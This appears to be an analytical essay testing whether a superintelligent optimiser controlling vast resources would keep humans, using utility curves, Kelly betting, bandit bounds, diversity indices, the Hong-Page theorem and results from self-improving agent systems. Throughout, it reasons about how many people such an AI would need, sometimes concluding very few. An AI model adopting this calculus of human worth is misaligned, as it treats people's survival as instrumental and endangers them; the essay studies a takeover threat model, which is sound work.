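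5/√a = 4.5/√b = 0.5/√h

The square roots of the shares are therefore in the ratio 10 : 9 : 1, and the shares are in the ratio 100 : 81 : 1. Alpha gets about 55%, Beta 44.5% and people 0.5%. The total is √182, or 13.49. Without people it would be √181, or 13.45, so including them adds about 0.3%.

With logarithms in place of square roots, returns diminish faster. The slopes are 10/a, 9/b and 1/h, and setting them equal gives Alpha 50%, Beta 45% and people 5%.

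If the AI controls the Sun's whole output, half a percent is a lot of energy, because the Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Under the square-root measure, people would get as much as the Earth receives now even if they were only a 35,000th as productive as Alpha. Under the logarithmic measure, they would get it even if they were only a billionth as productive. I know of no better mathematical argument that a powerful AI would leave people their sunlight.

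The case depends on how steep each curve is at zero. Square roots and logarithms are infinitely steep there, so the first bit of energy given to people always adds more knowledge than it would anywhere else, however little people produce. Real researchers are unlikely to follow such a curve, because the first person to join a project finds a limited number of facts. The measure 10 ln(1 + a) + 9 ln(1 + b) + ln(1 + h) also has diminishing returns, but its slopes at zero are 10, 9 and 1. With one unit of energy, the best division gives Alpha 58%, Beta 42% and people nothing. From there, more energy would add knowledge at a rate of 6.3 with either AI design and at most 1 with people.

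People do get a share under this measure once the AI has more than 17 units of energy, because by then Alpha and Beta have fallen to a rate of 1 as well. An AI with more energy is therefore more likely to have a use for people. But it could also use the extra energy on new designs. If it had a hundred more designs as productive as Alpha, each with its own diminishing returns, people would get nothing until it had more than 917 units.

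For the measure to reward variety, each kind also needs its own diminishing returns. If Alpha, Beta and people all search the same stock of facts, the diminishing returns apply to their combined effort, and the measure is √(10a + 9b + h). This is largest when the sum inside the root is largest, so the best choice is again to give everything to Alpha. A knowledge-maximiser would have this reason to keep people only if they could find things its own designs would miss.

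### Kinds that need one another

Kinds are complementary when each makes the others' work more valuable, as a surgeon and an anaesthetist do. In an extreme case, the measure multiplies the three outputs, giving 10a × 9b × h, or 90abh. If any kind gets nothing, the total is zero. The best division is a third each, whatever each kind's productivity, because doubling one kind's productivity doubles the total under every division.

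People do even better if the total equals the smallest of the three outputs, as on an assembly line that moves at the speed of its slowest station. The AI then makes 10a, 9b and h equal by giving 8% of the energy to Alpha, 9% to Beta and 83% to people, who need the most because they produce the least per unit of energy.

| Measure | Alpha | Beta | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 100% | 0% | 0% |
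| Square roots | 55% | 44.5% | 0.5% |
| Logarithms | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Logarithms of 1 + share | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Product | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Smallest output | 8% | 9% | 83% |

Complementarity protects people only if no machine can do their part with less energy. And by any ordinary measure, total knowledge could stay above zero even if people disappeared.

A group may also need its members to do different things without needing the members themselves to differ. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) worked out which objectives reward a division of labour. In their model, agents divide their effort among several tasks. One function combines the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and another combines the scores into a reward for the team.

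Suppose two robots must find two lost objects. One robot is enough for each search, so a search's score is the higher of the two robots' efforts, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If the robots have to behave identically, their best option is to put half their effort into each search, for a reward of 0.5. If each robot looks for a different object, the reward is 1. But if a search's score were the average of the two robots' efforts, the reward would stay at 0.5 even if they specialised. Amir and colleagues prove more generally that a division of labour helps when a task rewards one committed agent more than several half-committed ones, unless the team would do best to send every agent to the same task.

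In simulated agents trained to reach goals, play tag and play football, the gains appeared under the rewards for which the theory predicted them. However, once agents that shared a single neural network could sense one another, they learned to divide the work, and separate networks no longer had an advantage. An AI could get this kind of variety from copies of one program.

### Spreading bets

If an optimiser maximises the expected total and payoffs add up, it puts all its resources into the kind with the highest expected payoff, even when it is uncertain which kind is best. An optimiser that maximises long-run growth behaves differently.

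In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who gets tips about baseball games between equally matched teams and can still bet at even money. Suppose the tips are right 60% of the time. If he bets everything on every game, his expected wealth grows by 20% a game, faster than under any other plan. But he has only a 0.6% chance of winning ten games in a row, which would multiply his money by 1,024, and if he loses any of them he has nothing.

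Now suppose he bets a fraction f of his money each time. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Since he wins 60% of the games in the long run, his wealth grows at a rate of

0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

This is largest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. If he bets a fifth of his money each time, it grows by about 2% a game. Kelly showed that, with probability one, this gambler will eventually overtake anyone who bets a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

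The same reasoning applies to a race between several horses. If their chances of winning are 50%, 45% and 5%, and the track keeps none of the money, the gambler should divide his whole fortune among them in those proportions, whatever odds the track offers. Alpha, Beta and people get the same shares under the logarithmic measure, because the gambler is maximising the same expression.

A gambler may still bet nothing on an outsider if the track takes a cut. Suppose the track pays 2.7 times the stake whichever horse wins, instead of the 3 times it would pay if it kept nothing. A gambler following Kelly's rule then bets 43% of the available money on the favourite, 38% on the next horse and nothing on the outsider, and keeps the other 19%. People's upkeep would count against keeping them in much the same way.

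Biologists call a similar strategy bet-hedging. Many desert plants produce seeds that do not all sprout in the same year. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, a seed that sprouts leaves five seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and seeds that stay in the ground survive. If every seed sprouted in its first year, each would leave 2.5 seeds on average, but the first dry year would leave no seeds at all. If 37.5% sprout each year, the number of seeds is multiplied by 2.5 in wet years and by 0.625 in dry ones. The number then grows by about 25% a year over the long run, which is the highest rate possible. Seeds with the same genes can still sprout in different years.

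An AI would have this reason to hedge if it reinvested its gains and wanted them to compound. It might keep something else going in case a flaw destroyed every copy of itself at once. People could be that hedge for an AI that maximised knowledge, if its measure counted what they learned after it was gone. They could be a hedge for an AI that wanted paperclips only if they kept making paperclips without it. Even the knowledge-maximiser might prefer backup machines with independently written software.

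Kelly also describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. The gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return. An AI that had finished expanding and was using a steady supply of sunlight would be more like this gambler.

### How much exploring an optimiser needs to do

An optimiser could also try different options to learn which is best. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes exploitation, taking actions with known benefits, from exploration, sampling new actions in case they turn out better. Every learner has to balance the two, and it may seem that a very ambitious one would keep exploring forever.

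The standard model is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers whose success rates the player does not know. Suppose one lever pays out 60% of the time and the other 50%. A player who settles on a favourite too early may choose the wrong one, while a player who keeps switching wastes pulls on the worse lever. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit on how little exploring a player can get away with. Over a long run of T pulls, a player whose method works well whatever the success rates must pull the worse lever at least about

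ln T / D

times, where D measures how much each pull reveals about whether the worse lever might really be the better one. Here

D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

For a million pulls, ln T is about 13.8, so the player needs roughly 700 pulls of the worse lever, or 0.07% of the total. For a billion pulls, the number rises only to about 1,000, or one in a million. Good methods come close to this limit, so an efficient player uses a smaller share of its pulls to explore as the game gets longer.

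If the levers paid out 60% and 59% of the time, the player would need to pull the worse one about 66,500 times in a million pulls, because the difference would be harder to detect. So an AI would test people for longer if they were nearly as good as its own designs. If their abilities might change, it would have to keep checking, since the bound assumes fixed success rates. But occasional checks might be enough, and people, unlike levers, use resources such as food between checks.

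Yudkowsky drew a similar conclusion in 2009, without the mathematics, from thinking about boredom. He thinks evolution gave people a desire for a steady supply of new things to learn because it made them explore, but they now want novelty for its own sake. He warned against assuming that every rational agent must get bored because every agent has to explore. In his example, a paperclip maximiser does a lot of research at first, while better methods are still worth looking for. As the research yields less, it does less of it and makes more paperclips, repeating the best method it knows for ever without getting bored.

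Unlike a paperclip maximiser, a knowledge-maximiser may gain nothing from finding the same thing twice, so it has to keep moving on to new subjects. But it could look for all these varied facts in the same way, for example by using one design of telescope to find a million different stars. Like the paperclip maximiser, it would experiment with kinds of researcher only until finding a better one was no longer worth the search.

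### Variety as the measure itself

An AI might instead want variety for its own sake. Musk's "scope" may be a measure of variety, but he has not said how to calculate it. Ecologists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about how to measure variety.

Entropy is a common measure of variety. If the kinds in a population make up shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is zero when there is only one kind and highest when all the kinds are equally common. Two equally common kinds have an entropy of 0.69, which is hard to interpret. Jost's *Entropy and diversity* recommends converting such figures into an effective number of kinds, which is the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy. For an entropy of 0.69, that is e to the power of 0.69, or about 2.

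The conversion can matter a great deal. If a meteorite wipes out 9,000 of an island's 10,000 equally common species, the effective number of species falls by 90%, but entropy falls by only 25%. Another popular index, the chance that two randomly chosen individuals belong to different species, falls by less than 0.1%, so an AI that maximised it could wipe out nine-tenths of all species with almost no effect on its score.

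Ecologists also disagree about how much rare kinds should count. Hill numbers, named after the ecologist Mark Hill, leave the choice open:

effective number = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

Rare kinds matter less as q increases. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its value approaches the exponential of entropy as q approaches 1. Suppose that 99% of all minds are identical copies of Alpha, 1% are human, and the index treats humans as one kind with nothing in common with Alpha.

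| q | What the index depends on | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | How many kinds there are | 2 |
| 1 | Entropy | 1.06 |
| 2 | The chance that two random minds are the same kind | 1.02 |
| Infinity | The share of the commonest kind | 1.01 |

Without people, every figure would be 1. With q = 0, the AI's score would halve if people died out, but one living person would be enough to prevent that. For any q above 0, equal shares give the highest score, so the AI would do best to make half of all minds human. This assumes that the AI has only one design. If there were 999 AI designs, all entirely unlike one another and unlike humans, the human share that gives the highest score would be a thousandth.

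The index also depends only on shares, not on how many people there are. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, point out that if half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity does not change, because the proportions stay the same. An AI that cared only about the index could therefore keep just eight people and eight copies of Alpha.

### Why billions of similar people add little

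None of these indices takes account of how different the kinds are. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, complain that standard indices treat six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Their own index gives every pair of kinds a similarity between 0, for nothing in common, and 1, for identical. At q = 2, the effective number of kinds is

1 / (average similarity of two individuals chosen at random)

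Suppose two equally common kinds are 99% similar. Half the time, two random individuals belong to the same kind and have a similarity of 1. The rest of the time, their similarity is 0.99. The average is 0.995, so the two kinds count as 1/0.995, or about 1.005 kinds.

If every person is a separate kind and any two are 99% similar, ten people count as about 1.009 kinds and eight billion as about 1.010. Going from one person to ten therefore provides about 90% of the increase that any number of people could provide. The choice of q makes no difference here, because everyone is equally unusual.

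The figure of 99% is an example, and the result depends heavily on it. Leinster and Cobbold accept that diversity depends on which characteristics the user thinks are important. Strains of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium* look almost identical across their whole genomes, but differ much more in the part that determines how the immune system recognises them. Similarly, people might be nearly identical in their biology but very different in what they know.

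But if every two people have a similarity of s, they count as at most 1/s kinds, no matter how many people there are. With a similarity of 1%, the limit is 100 kinds, and 99 people already count as 50. For eight billion people to count as even a million kinds, their average similarity would have to be below one in a million. People who share a language, a school syllabus or a body plan are unlikely to differ that much on any measure that includes those things.

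Similarity could also work in people's favour if the AI's own designs resembled one another. Leinster and Meckes consider a pond with one species of newt and two similar species of frog. With the similarities they chose, the most diverse mixture for every value of q is 47.8% newts and 26.1% of each frog. In a world of similar AIs, people would be like the newts, and the most diverse mixture would include a large share of them because they differ from the AIs.

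But the most diverse mixture can also leave out a kind. Suppose an AI designs two sorts of mind that are only 20% similar to each other, and people are 80% similar to both. With equal shares, the three kinds count as 1.36 kinds at q = 2. Without people, the other two count as 1.67, because people have so much in common with both. Leinster and Meckes show that the most diverse mixture keeps every kind if each kind's similarities to all the others add up to less than 1. For eight billion people counted separately, the average similarity would have to be below about one in eight billion. They also prove that the most diverse mixture keeps every kind if the similarities come from a family tree, as they might if the AI compared species by how long ago they diverged. Humans would then stay in the mixture as a species, but the result doesn't guarantee any particular number of people.

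An AI that could choose what to count as a kind could include things other than minds. As Alexander feared with the curious AI, it might find that random noise provided more variety than minds for the same energy.

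## What the theorems about diverse groups prove

An AI that doesn't value variety for its own sake could still want it if varied groups of researchers found better answers than uniform ones. The best-known mathematical argument that they do is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the source of the slogan "diversity trumps ability". Hong and Page use "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and search for a solution, rather than differences in background or values.

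Their model starts with a finite set of possible solutions, one of which is better than all the rest. A solver begins at some solution, looks for improvements and stops when it can find no more. Its ability is the average value of its stopping points over all possible starting points. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped, and the group stops when no solver can find an improvement.

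The theorem assumes that:

- no solver ever replaces a solution with a worse one;
- no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point;
- for every solution except the best, at least one solver can improve it;
- one solver has a higher average than any other;
- the pool of candidates is very large and contains many copies of each solver.

All the solvers also agree on which solutions are better. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets these conditions. Here it is with values out of 100:

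| Starting value | Solver 1 reaches | Solver 2 reaches | Solver 3 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Solver 1 averages 75, and the others average 68.75 each. From a start of 25, Solver 1 gets to 50, Solver 2 gets from there to 75, and Solver 1 gets from 75 to 100. Together the three reach 100 from every start. Ten copies of Solver 1 would still average 75, because they would all get stuck in the same places. Romaniega says that a group without Solver 1 could not beat it here, but this seems to be a mistake, because Solvers 2 and 3 average 81.25 as a pair, though each is weaker than Solver 1 alone.

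### Why the random group wins

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, the theorem's best-known critic, also gives the clearest account of its proof. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), she imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die, with Solver 1 the best. If a group is chosen by throwing the die 50 times, there is a 99.9% chance that it includes all six solvers. Such a group always finds the best solution, because whenever one solver gets stuck short of it, another can improve on that solver's answer.

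If we now throw the die 10,000 times, face 1 comes up about 1,667 times, so the 50 best solvers are all copies of Solver 1. Together they do no better than a single copy, which by assumption sometimes fails, so the random group does better. The chance of an exception shrinks towards zero as the numbers grow, which is why the theorem can guarantee group sizes that work "with probability one".

The published theorem needs a small correction. Hong and Page assumed only that, for each imperfect solution, at least one solver would move away from it. If two solutions are equally good, solvers can move from one to the other without improving anything, and Thompson gives an example in which this makes the theorem false. The theorem holds if we also assume that no two solutions have the same value.

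### The simulation

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which is closer to the situation the slogan brings to mind. They arranged 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver is a list of three different numbers, which set how many steps ahead it looks.

Their example uses a smaller ring of 200 points and a solver with the numbers 1, 4 and 11. The solver starts at point 194 and checks one step ahead, at 195. If the value there is no higher, it checks four steps ahead, at 198, and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks eleven steps beyond 198, which is past the end of the ring, at point 9. If it moves there, it goes back to its first number and checks point 10. It stops when none of its three numbers leads to a higher value.

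With numbers from 1 to 12 there are 1,320 possible solvers. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 as individuals and ten random ones 85.6, but as groups the ten best scored 93.2 and the random ten 94.7. The averages over 50 trials were similar:

| Size of group | Numbers available | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
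| 20 | 1 to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 1 to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best solvers lose to a random group because they resemble one another. Grim, Singer and colleagues reproduced the result with groups of nine in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. On one of their rings, the nine best solvers all used both 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the twelve numbers, while nine random solvers would use about eleven.

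### Whether the theorem assumes its conclusion

Thompson thinks the theorem has almost no content. Its assumptions imply that the whole pool working together always succeeds and that the best solver working alone sometimes fails. From there it is a short step to the conclusion that the whole pool does better. Romaniega separates this step from the rest of the proof and shows that the remaining mathematics, which concerns random draws, would apply equally well to coloured stones in a box.

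The two critics also object to how Hong and Page apply the theorem. Hong and Page say their paper gives conditions under which a firm with 1,000 applicants would do better to hire 20 at random than to hire the 20 with the highest scores. But the theorem compares a group that contains every solver it needs with copies of the single best solver. A real firm would choose among different people, and the 20 highest scorers might differ a good deal from one another.

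Romaniega points out that real people can also divide up a job. In the theorem, a million Einsteins do no better than one, because each repeats the work of the one before. If copies could split the work, or pick up where the last one ran out of time, the proof would fail. Romaniega then changes the assumptions so that solvers can disagree and some can make a solution worse. He proves that a competent group with limited diversity beats a fully diverse group with slightly less ability. He doesn't claim that this theorem describes society either, only that a modest change in the assumptions is enough to reverse the slogan.

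Defenders have answered some of these objections. In the original paper, Hong and Page say that the identical copies come from their choice of a finite model, and that in a more general version the best solvers only become similar. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and argues that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. On the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson's more modest reading, most people assume that the best team consists of the best individuals, as in a relay race, and Hong and Page show that this is not true by definition.

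The criticism doesn't refute that modest reading, because a theorem can follow easily from its assumptions and still correct a common mistake. But the theorem doesn't show how often its assumptions hold, which is the important question for the argument about AI.

### Diversity or randomness

Thompson also objects to the simulation. She built groups with the maximum diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median random group. She concluded that the random groups had won because of their randomness, which often improves algorithms. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the original interpretation and argues that the dispute shows a need for clearer measures of diversity.

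The measure does seem to be the problem. It compares two solvers position by position, so it counts the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different although they contain the same numbers. With 20 numbers available, ten solvers could get the highest possible diversity score while using only ten numbers between them, whereas ten random solvers would use about sixteen. When Grim and colleagues built groups that repeated as few numbers as possible, those groups beat random ones at every setting they tested. Having many different moves available helps a group, whether or not its members are picked at random.

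### When expertise wins

On a random ring, the value of one point doesn't help predict the value of the next. Few real problems are like that. A slightly longer bridge usually costs about as much as the original, and a slightly different drug often has a similar effect. Grim and colleagues therefore tested smoother rings, setting random values at only some of the points and connecting those points with slopes. A ring's smoothness is roughly the average distance between those points.

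They found that on random rings the "best" solvers were mostly lucky. A solver's score on one ring had a correlation of only 0.16 with its score on another, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. At a smoothness of 2 the correlation was 0.96, so a solver that did well once tended to do well again. They think only repeatable success like this should be called expertise.

The best solvers also began to beat the random group. With numbers from 1 to 12, the random group did better only when the smoothness was below 4. Beyond that, the margin was small. At a smoothness of 6, the best solvers averaged 0.760 and the random ones 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the solvers more numbers to choose from helped the random groups, which were ahead again at a smoothness of 8 once the numbers ran up to 24.

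How the group worked together also mattered. When all the members searched at once and then restarted from the best result, groups that mixed experts and random solvers beat groups of only experts or only random solvers. Among groups of nine, those with three or four experts did best. This is encouraging for the hope that humans and AI would do better together than apart, although the experts and random solvers came from the same pool and did not differ very much in ability.

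*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another attempt to replicate Hong and Page's work, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models do not reliably show when it does.

### Averaging predictions

Diverse groups may have a clearer advantage at estimating a quantity, such as next year's harvest. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability for such estimates but less for hard technical problems.

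Page uses an identity about averages to explain the advantage. Let t be the truth, x each person's guess and m the average guess. Each person's error is x − t, which equals (x − m) + (m − t). Squaring this gives

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average over everyone. The middle term disappears because the guesses above m exactly balance those below it. The average of (x − m)² is the variance of the guesses, so

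squared error of the average = average squared error − variance

Suppose the truth is 90 and two people guess 80 and 120. Their squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. Their average guess is 100, and each guess is 20 away from it, so the variance is 400. The average guess misses the truth by 10, so its squared error is 100, which equals the average squared error minus the variance (500 − 400).

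The identity always holds, and it shows that a group's average guess can't be worse than its members' guesses are on average. It doesn't show that more variety makes a group more accurate. If the two people guessed 70 and 130 instead, the variance would rise from 400 to 900, but the average squared error would rise from 500 to 1,000, so the squared error of their average guess would still be 100. Individual accuracy can reduce the group's error as much as variety can, and in this example it can reduce it more. If both people guessed 92, they would have no variety, and the squared error of their average guess would be only 4.

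Now suppose an AI guesses 92 and a person guesses 70. Their average is 81, so weighting the two guesses equally raises the AI's squared error from 4 to 81. A sensible AI would give the person less weight. If the AI's squared error is typically 4 and the person's 400, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the person is about 1%, which lowers the squared error by 1%, to 3.96.

Many people would help much more if their errors were unrelated. The average of a hundred such people would have a squared error of 4, as good as the AI's, and combining the two would halve the squared error to 2. But people read the same books and make many of the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of just 0.1, even eight billion people could not get the squared error of their average below 40. Combining that average with the AI's own guess would reduce the AI's squared error from 4 to about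 3.6. That gain might be worth having for an important forecast, but a hundred people would already provide most of it.

### Disagreement that ends

Besides searching or guessing differently, scientists can disagree about which theory is worth pursuing. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) studies how long such disagreement should last, using a model of a community of scientists who learn from one another's results as well as their own. A few unlucky early results may persuade everyone to drop the better theory, and since nobody then tests it, nobody discovers the mistake.

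Suppose, for example, that an old treatment works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. Two laboratories each try the new treatment on ten patients, and give it up if it seems worse than the old one. If they pool their results, there is about a 13% chance that fewer than ten of the twenty patients recover and both laboratories give up. If each looks only at its own results, it has a 17% chance of giving up, but the chance that both do so is only about 3%. If one continues, it will gather more evidence and can eventually convince the other.

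Each laboratory must eventually report its evidence, however. If the laboratories never compared results, there would be a 28% chance that one of them kept the new treatment while the other went back to the old, worse one, perhaps permanently. Zollman calls the ideal *transient diversity*, a variety of opinion that lasts long enough for the community to test the options properly and then ends.

He found that scientists can produce it by sharing less information or by starting with beliefs so extreme that changing them takes a lot of evidence. Either method can help a community, but combining them makes disagreement last indefinitely, so the community never settles on the truth. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) likewise warns that the mechanisms that keep several theories under consideration can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful one.

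Mill wanted sincere opponents to keep challenging accepted opinions. Zollman's model supports him while a question is open, but much less once there is enough evidence to settle it. An AI could also arrange this kind of disagreement among its own programs. It could stop some of them from seeing the others' results, or make some of them hard to persuade, and then let them share everything when they had run enough tests. It would not need to keep a program, or a person, that still believed the losing theory.

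### What an optimiser could infer

An optimiser should take this work's warning about copies very seriously. Assuming copies is odd for a firm that is hiring people but realistic for software, which can be duplicated exactly. A million identical copies of an AI might all get stuck in the same place, so the theorem, like Hanson's argument about cultures, gives the AI a reason to make its copies differ. The theorem doesn't require the different methods to come from people.

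The AI would also have little reason to want many people. The proof needs only one copy of each useful solver. In the simulation with numbers from 1 to 12, doubling the random group from ten solvers to twenty raised its score only from 94.53 to 94.72.

People could be useful despite their low ability. In principle, a solver that could improve only one solution in a million would be worth having if everyone else got stuck at that one. But the theorem assumes that somebody can always make the improvement, and it gives no reason to think that people could do so where a far more capable AI had failed. Hong and Page's solvers also differed little in ability, with the worst in their typical run scoring only three points less than the best. Thompson notes that a solver that checked every point on the ring would always find the highest one and so would need no help. For most real problems, no AI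 could check every possible solution, so even a very capable one would sometimes get stuck. Experiments would have to show whether people could then help it.

The model also assumes that every solver has the same goal, though people's goals differ. If Romaniega's example had a fourth solver that preferred the solution worth 25 and moved the group back there whenever it could, the group would never settle on the best solution, however good the other three solvers were. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that models of scientific communities usually make a similar assumption, that scientists with the same evidence agree on how good each approach is.

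An AI could get around this by treating people as a source of suggestions and accepting only those that raised its own score. Somebody who wants to cure a disease might suggest a useful experiment to an AI whose only goal is knowledge. But testing takes resources. If each test uses 1 unit and a good suggestion is worth 10,000, the AI gains from testing when one suggestion in a thousand is good, but not when one in a million is. Some suggestions would also be too hard to test in advance, so the AI would have to rely on whoever made them. It would have more reason to rely on a program that shared its goal than on a person with a different one.

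## What experiments with AI systems show about variety

Engineers have built AI systems that collect suggestions, test each one automatically and store a varied selection of the results. These systems are the closest thing to an experimental test of whether an optimiser gains from variety. Most keep a variety of designs, programs or answers, but none keeps a variety of final values.

### Searches that keep an archive

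A simple search program keeps the best solution it has found and tries small changes to it, so it can get stuck the same way Hong and Page's solvers do. Quality-diversity search is meant to avoid this by keeping good solutions of many different kinds. Mouret and Clune (2015) describe an influential version, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*.

Suppose an engineer wants fast robots and is interested in how height and weight affect speed. She divides each into ten ranges, which gives a grid of 100 cells. The program then works like this:

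1. It creates some random robots, measures the speed, height and weight of each, and puts each in the matching cell. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps only the fastest.
2. It picks a robot from the grid at random and makes a copy with random changes.
3. It tests the copy and finds the cell for its height and weight.
4. If that cell is empty or holds a slower robot, the copy goes in and the program deletes the old occupant.
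5. It goes back to step 2 until it runs out of time.

MAP-Elites keeps a tall, heavy robot that barely crawls as long as no other tall, heavy robot is faster. Changes to that robot may eventually produce a design that outruns every small robot, whereas a program that kept only the fastest robot would have deleted the slow one early on. Mouret and Clune report that the best solution MAP-Elites finds is often better than the best from standard methods, though they call their experiments preliminary. They also cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together gave better results in each cell than searching each one separately.

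The grid preserves only the differences that the engineer chose to include. If she didn't include colour, the robots may all end up grey. It also keeps at most one robot per cell, so an AI that treated people this way would not need many of them.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs automatically. The system gives a language model a program from its database, along with others for inspiration, and prompts it to improve the first. It then runs and scores the result. The database uses ideas from MAP-Elites and from "island" models, in which groups of programs develop mostly separately. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into the database.

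AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method known since 1969 needed 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that also uses islands, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

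It is harder to tell how much of this success came from variety. Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that gave the language model the same starting program every time, and that version did much worse. But it lacked both the varied database and the ability to build on its own progress, so the comparison can't separate their effects. They also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved the results on one measure, even when that was the only one they cared about, which is a better clue. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, and that seeing them prompts the language model to make more varied suggestions.

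### What happens without the archive

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the argument about an AI and its population, because the system's archive contains agents. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite this program but not the language model. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, a second language model studies the agent's failures and proposes an improvement, and the agent writes the improvement into a new version of itself. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive, even if it scores poorly, unless it can no longer edit code.

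The system favours agents that score well and have few working descendants. The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5)))

and n is the number of new agents it has produced that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of the problems and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one.

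Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran one version that kept only the latest working agent and another that always built on the best agent so far.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
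| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Can build on any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. This comparison makes variety look more important than it is, because a system that keeps only its latest agent also loses its best one whenever a change goes wrong. The version that always builds on the best agent avoids that problem, and it achieved about two-thirds of the full system's improvement on both tests, so roughly a third came from being able to build on other agents. On SWE-bench, two of the final winner's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a system that always built on the best agent would have abandoned that line.

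The size of this benefit is uncertain. On Polyglot, the last two rows differ by only four problems out of 50. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But the other version's results may vary more. When Zhang and colleagues tested the winner on the whole of Polyglot, it scored 30.7%, compared with 38% on the smaller set. The smaller set was probably not easier, because the starting agent scored about the same on both. The top scorer on a short test tends to be an agent that was partly lucky.

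Still, this is evidence that an optimiser can do better by keeping agents that are not currently the best. Some of those agents turned out to be useful only much later, so it is also evidence about option value. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants. An AI that judged people this way might keep some who contributed nothing now if it expected their descendants to contribute later.

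But an agent in the archive is only a set of files, which uses almost no resources until the system selects it and can then be run in any number of copies. The nearest human equivalent is a stored brain scan. Even among programs, the variety was expensive. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for a run without the archive. The system also scores every agent on the same problems, so an agent that pursued some aim of its own would get no credit for it.

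### Mixing different language models

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine can test every candidate automatically. For questions without such a test, engineers can ask several language models and have another model combine their answers. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged models in layers and gave each model all the answers from the previous layer. Their mixture of freely available models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni.

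The mixture might have won because its members were different, or just because the last model had several answers to work with. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They took six models that individually scored between 25.4% and 53.1% on the same test. Combining answers from all six gave 59.1%, but combining six answers from the best model alone gave 65.7%. One model can answer the same question in different ways because language models choose their words partly at random. Wang and colleagues had got a different result from a similar comparison, and Li and colleagues suspect this was because Wang's team used a weaker model for the repeated answers.

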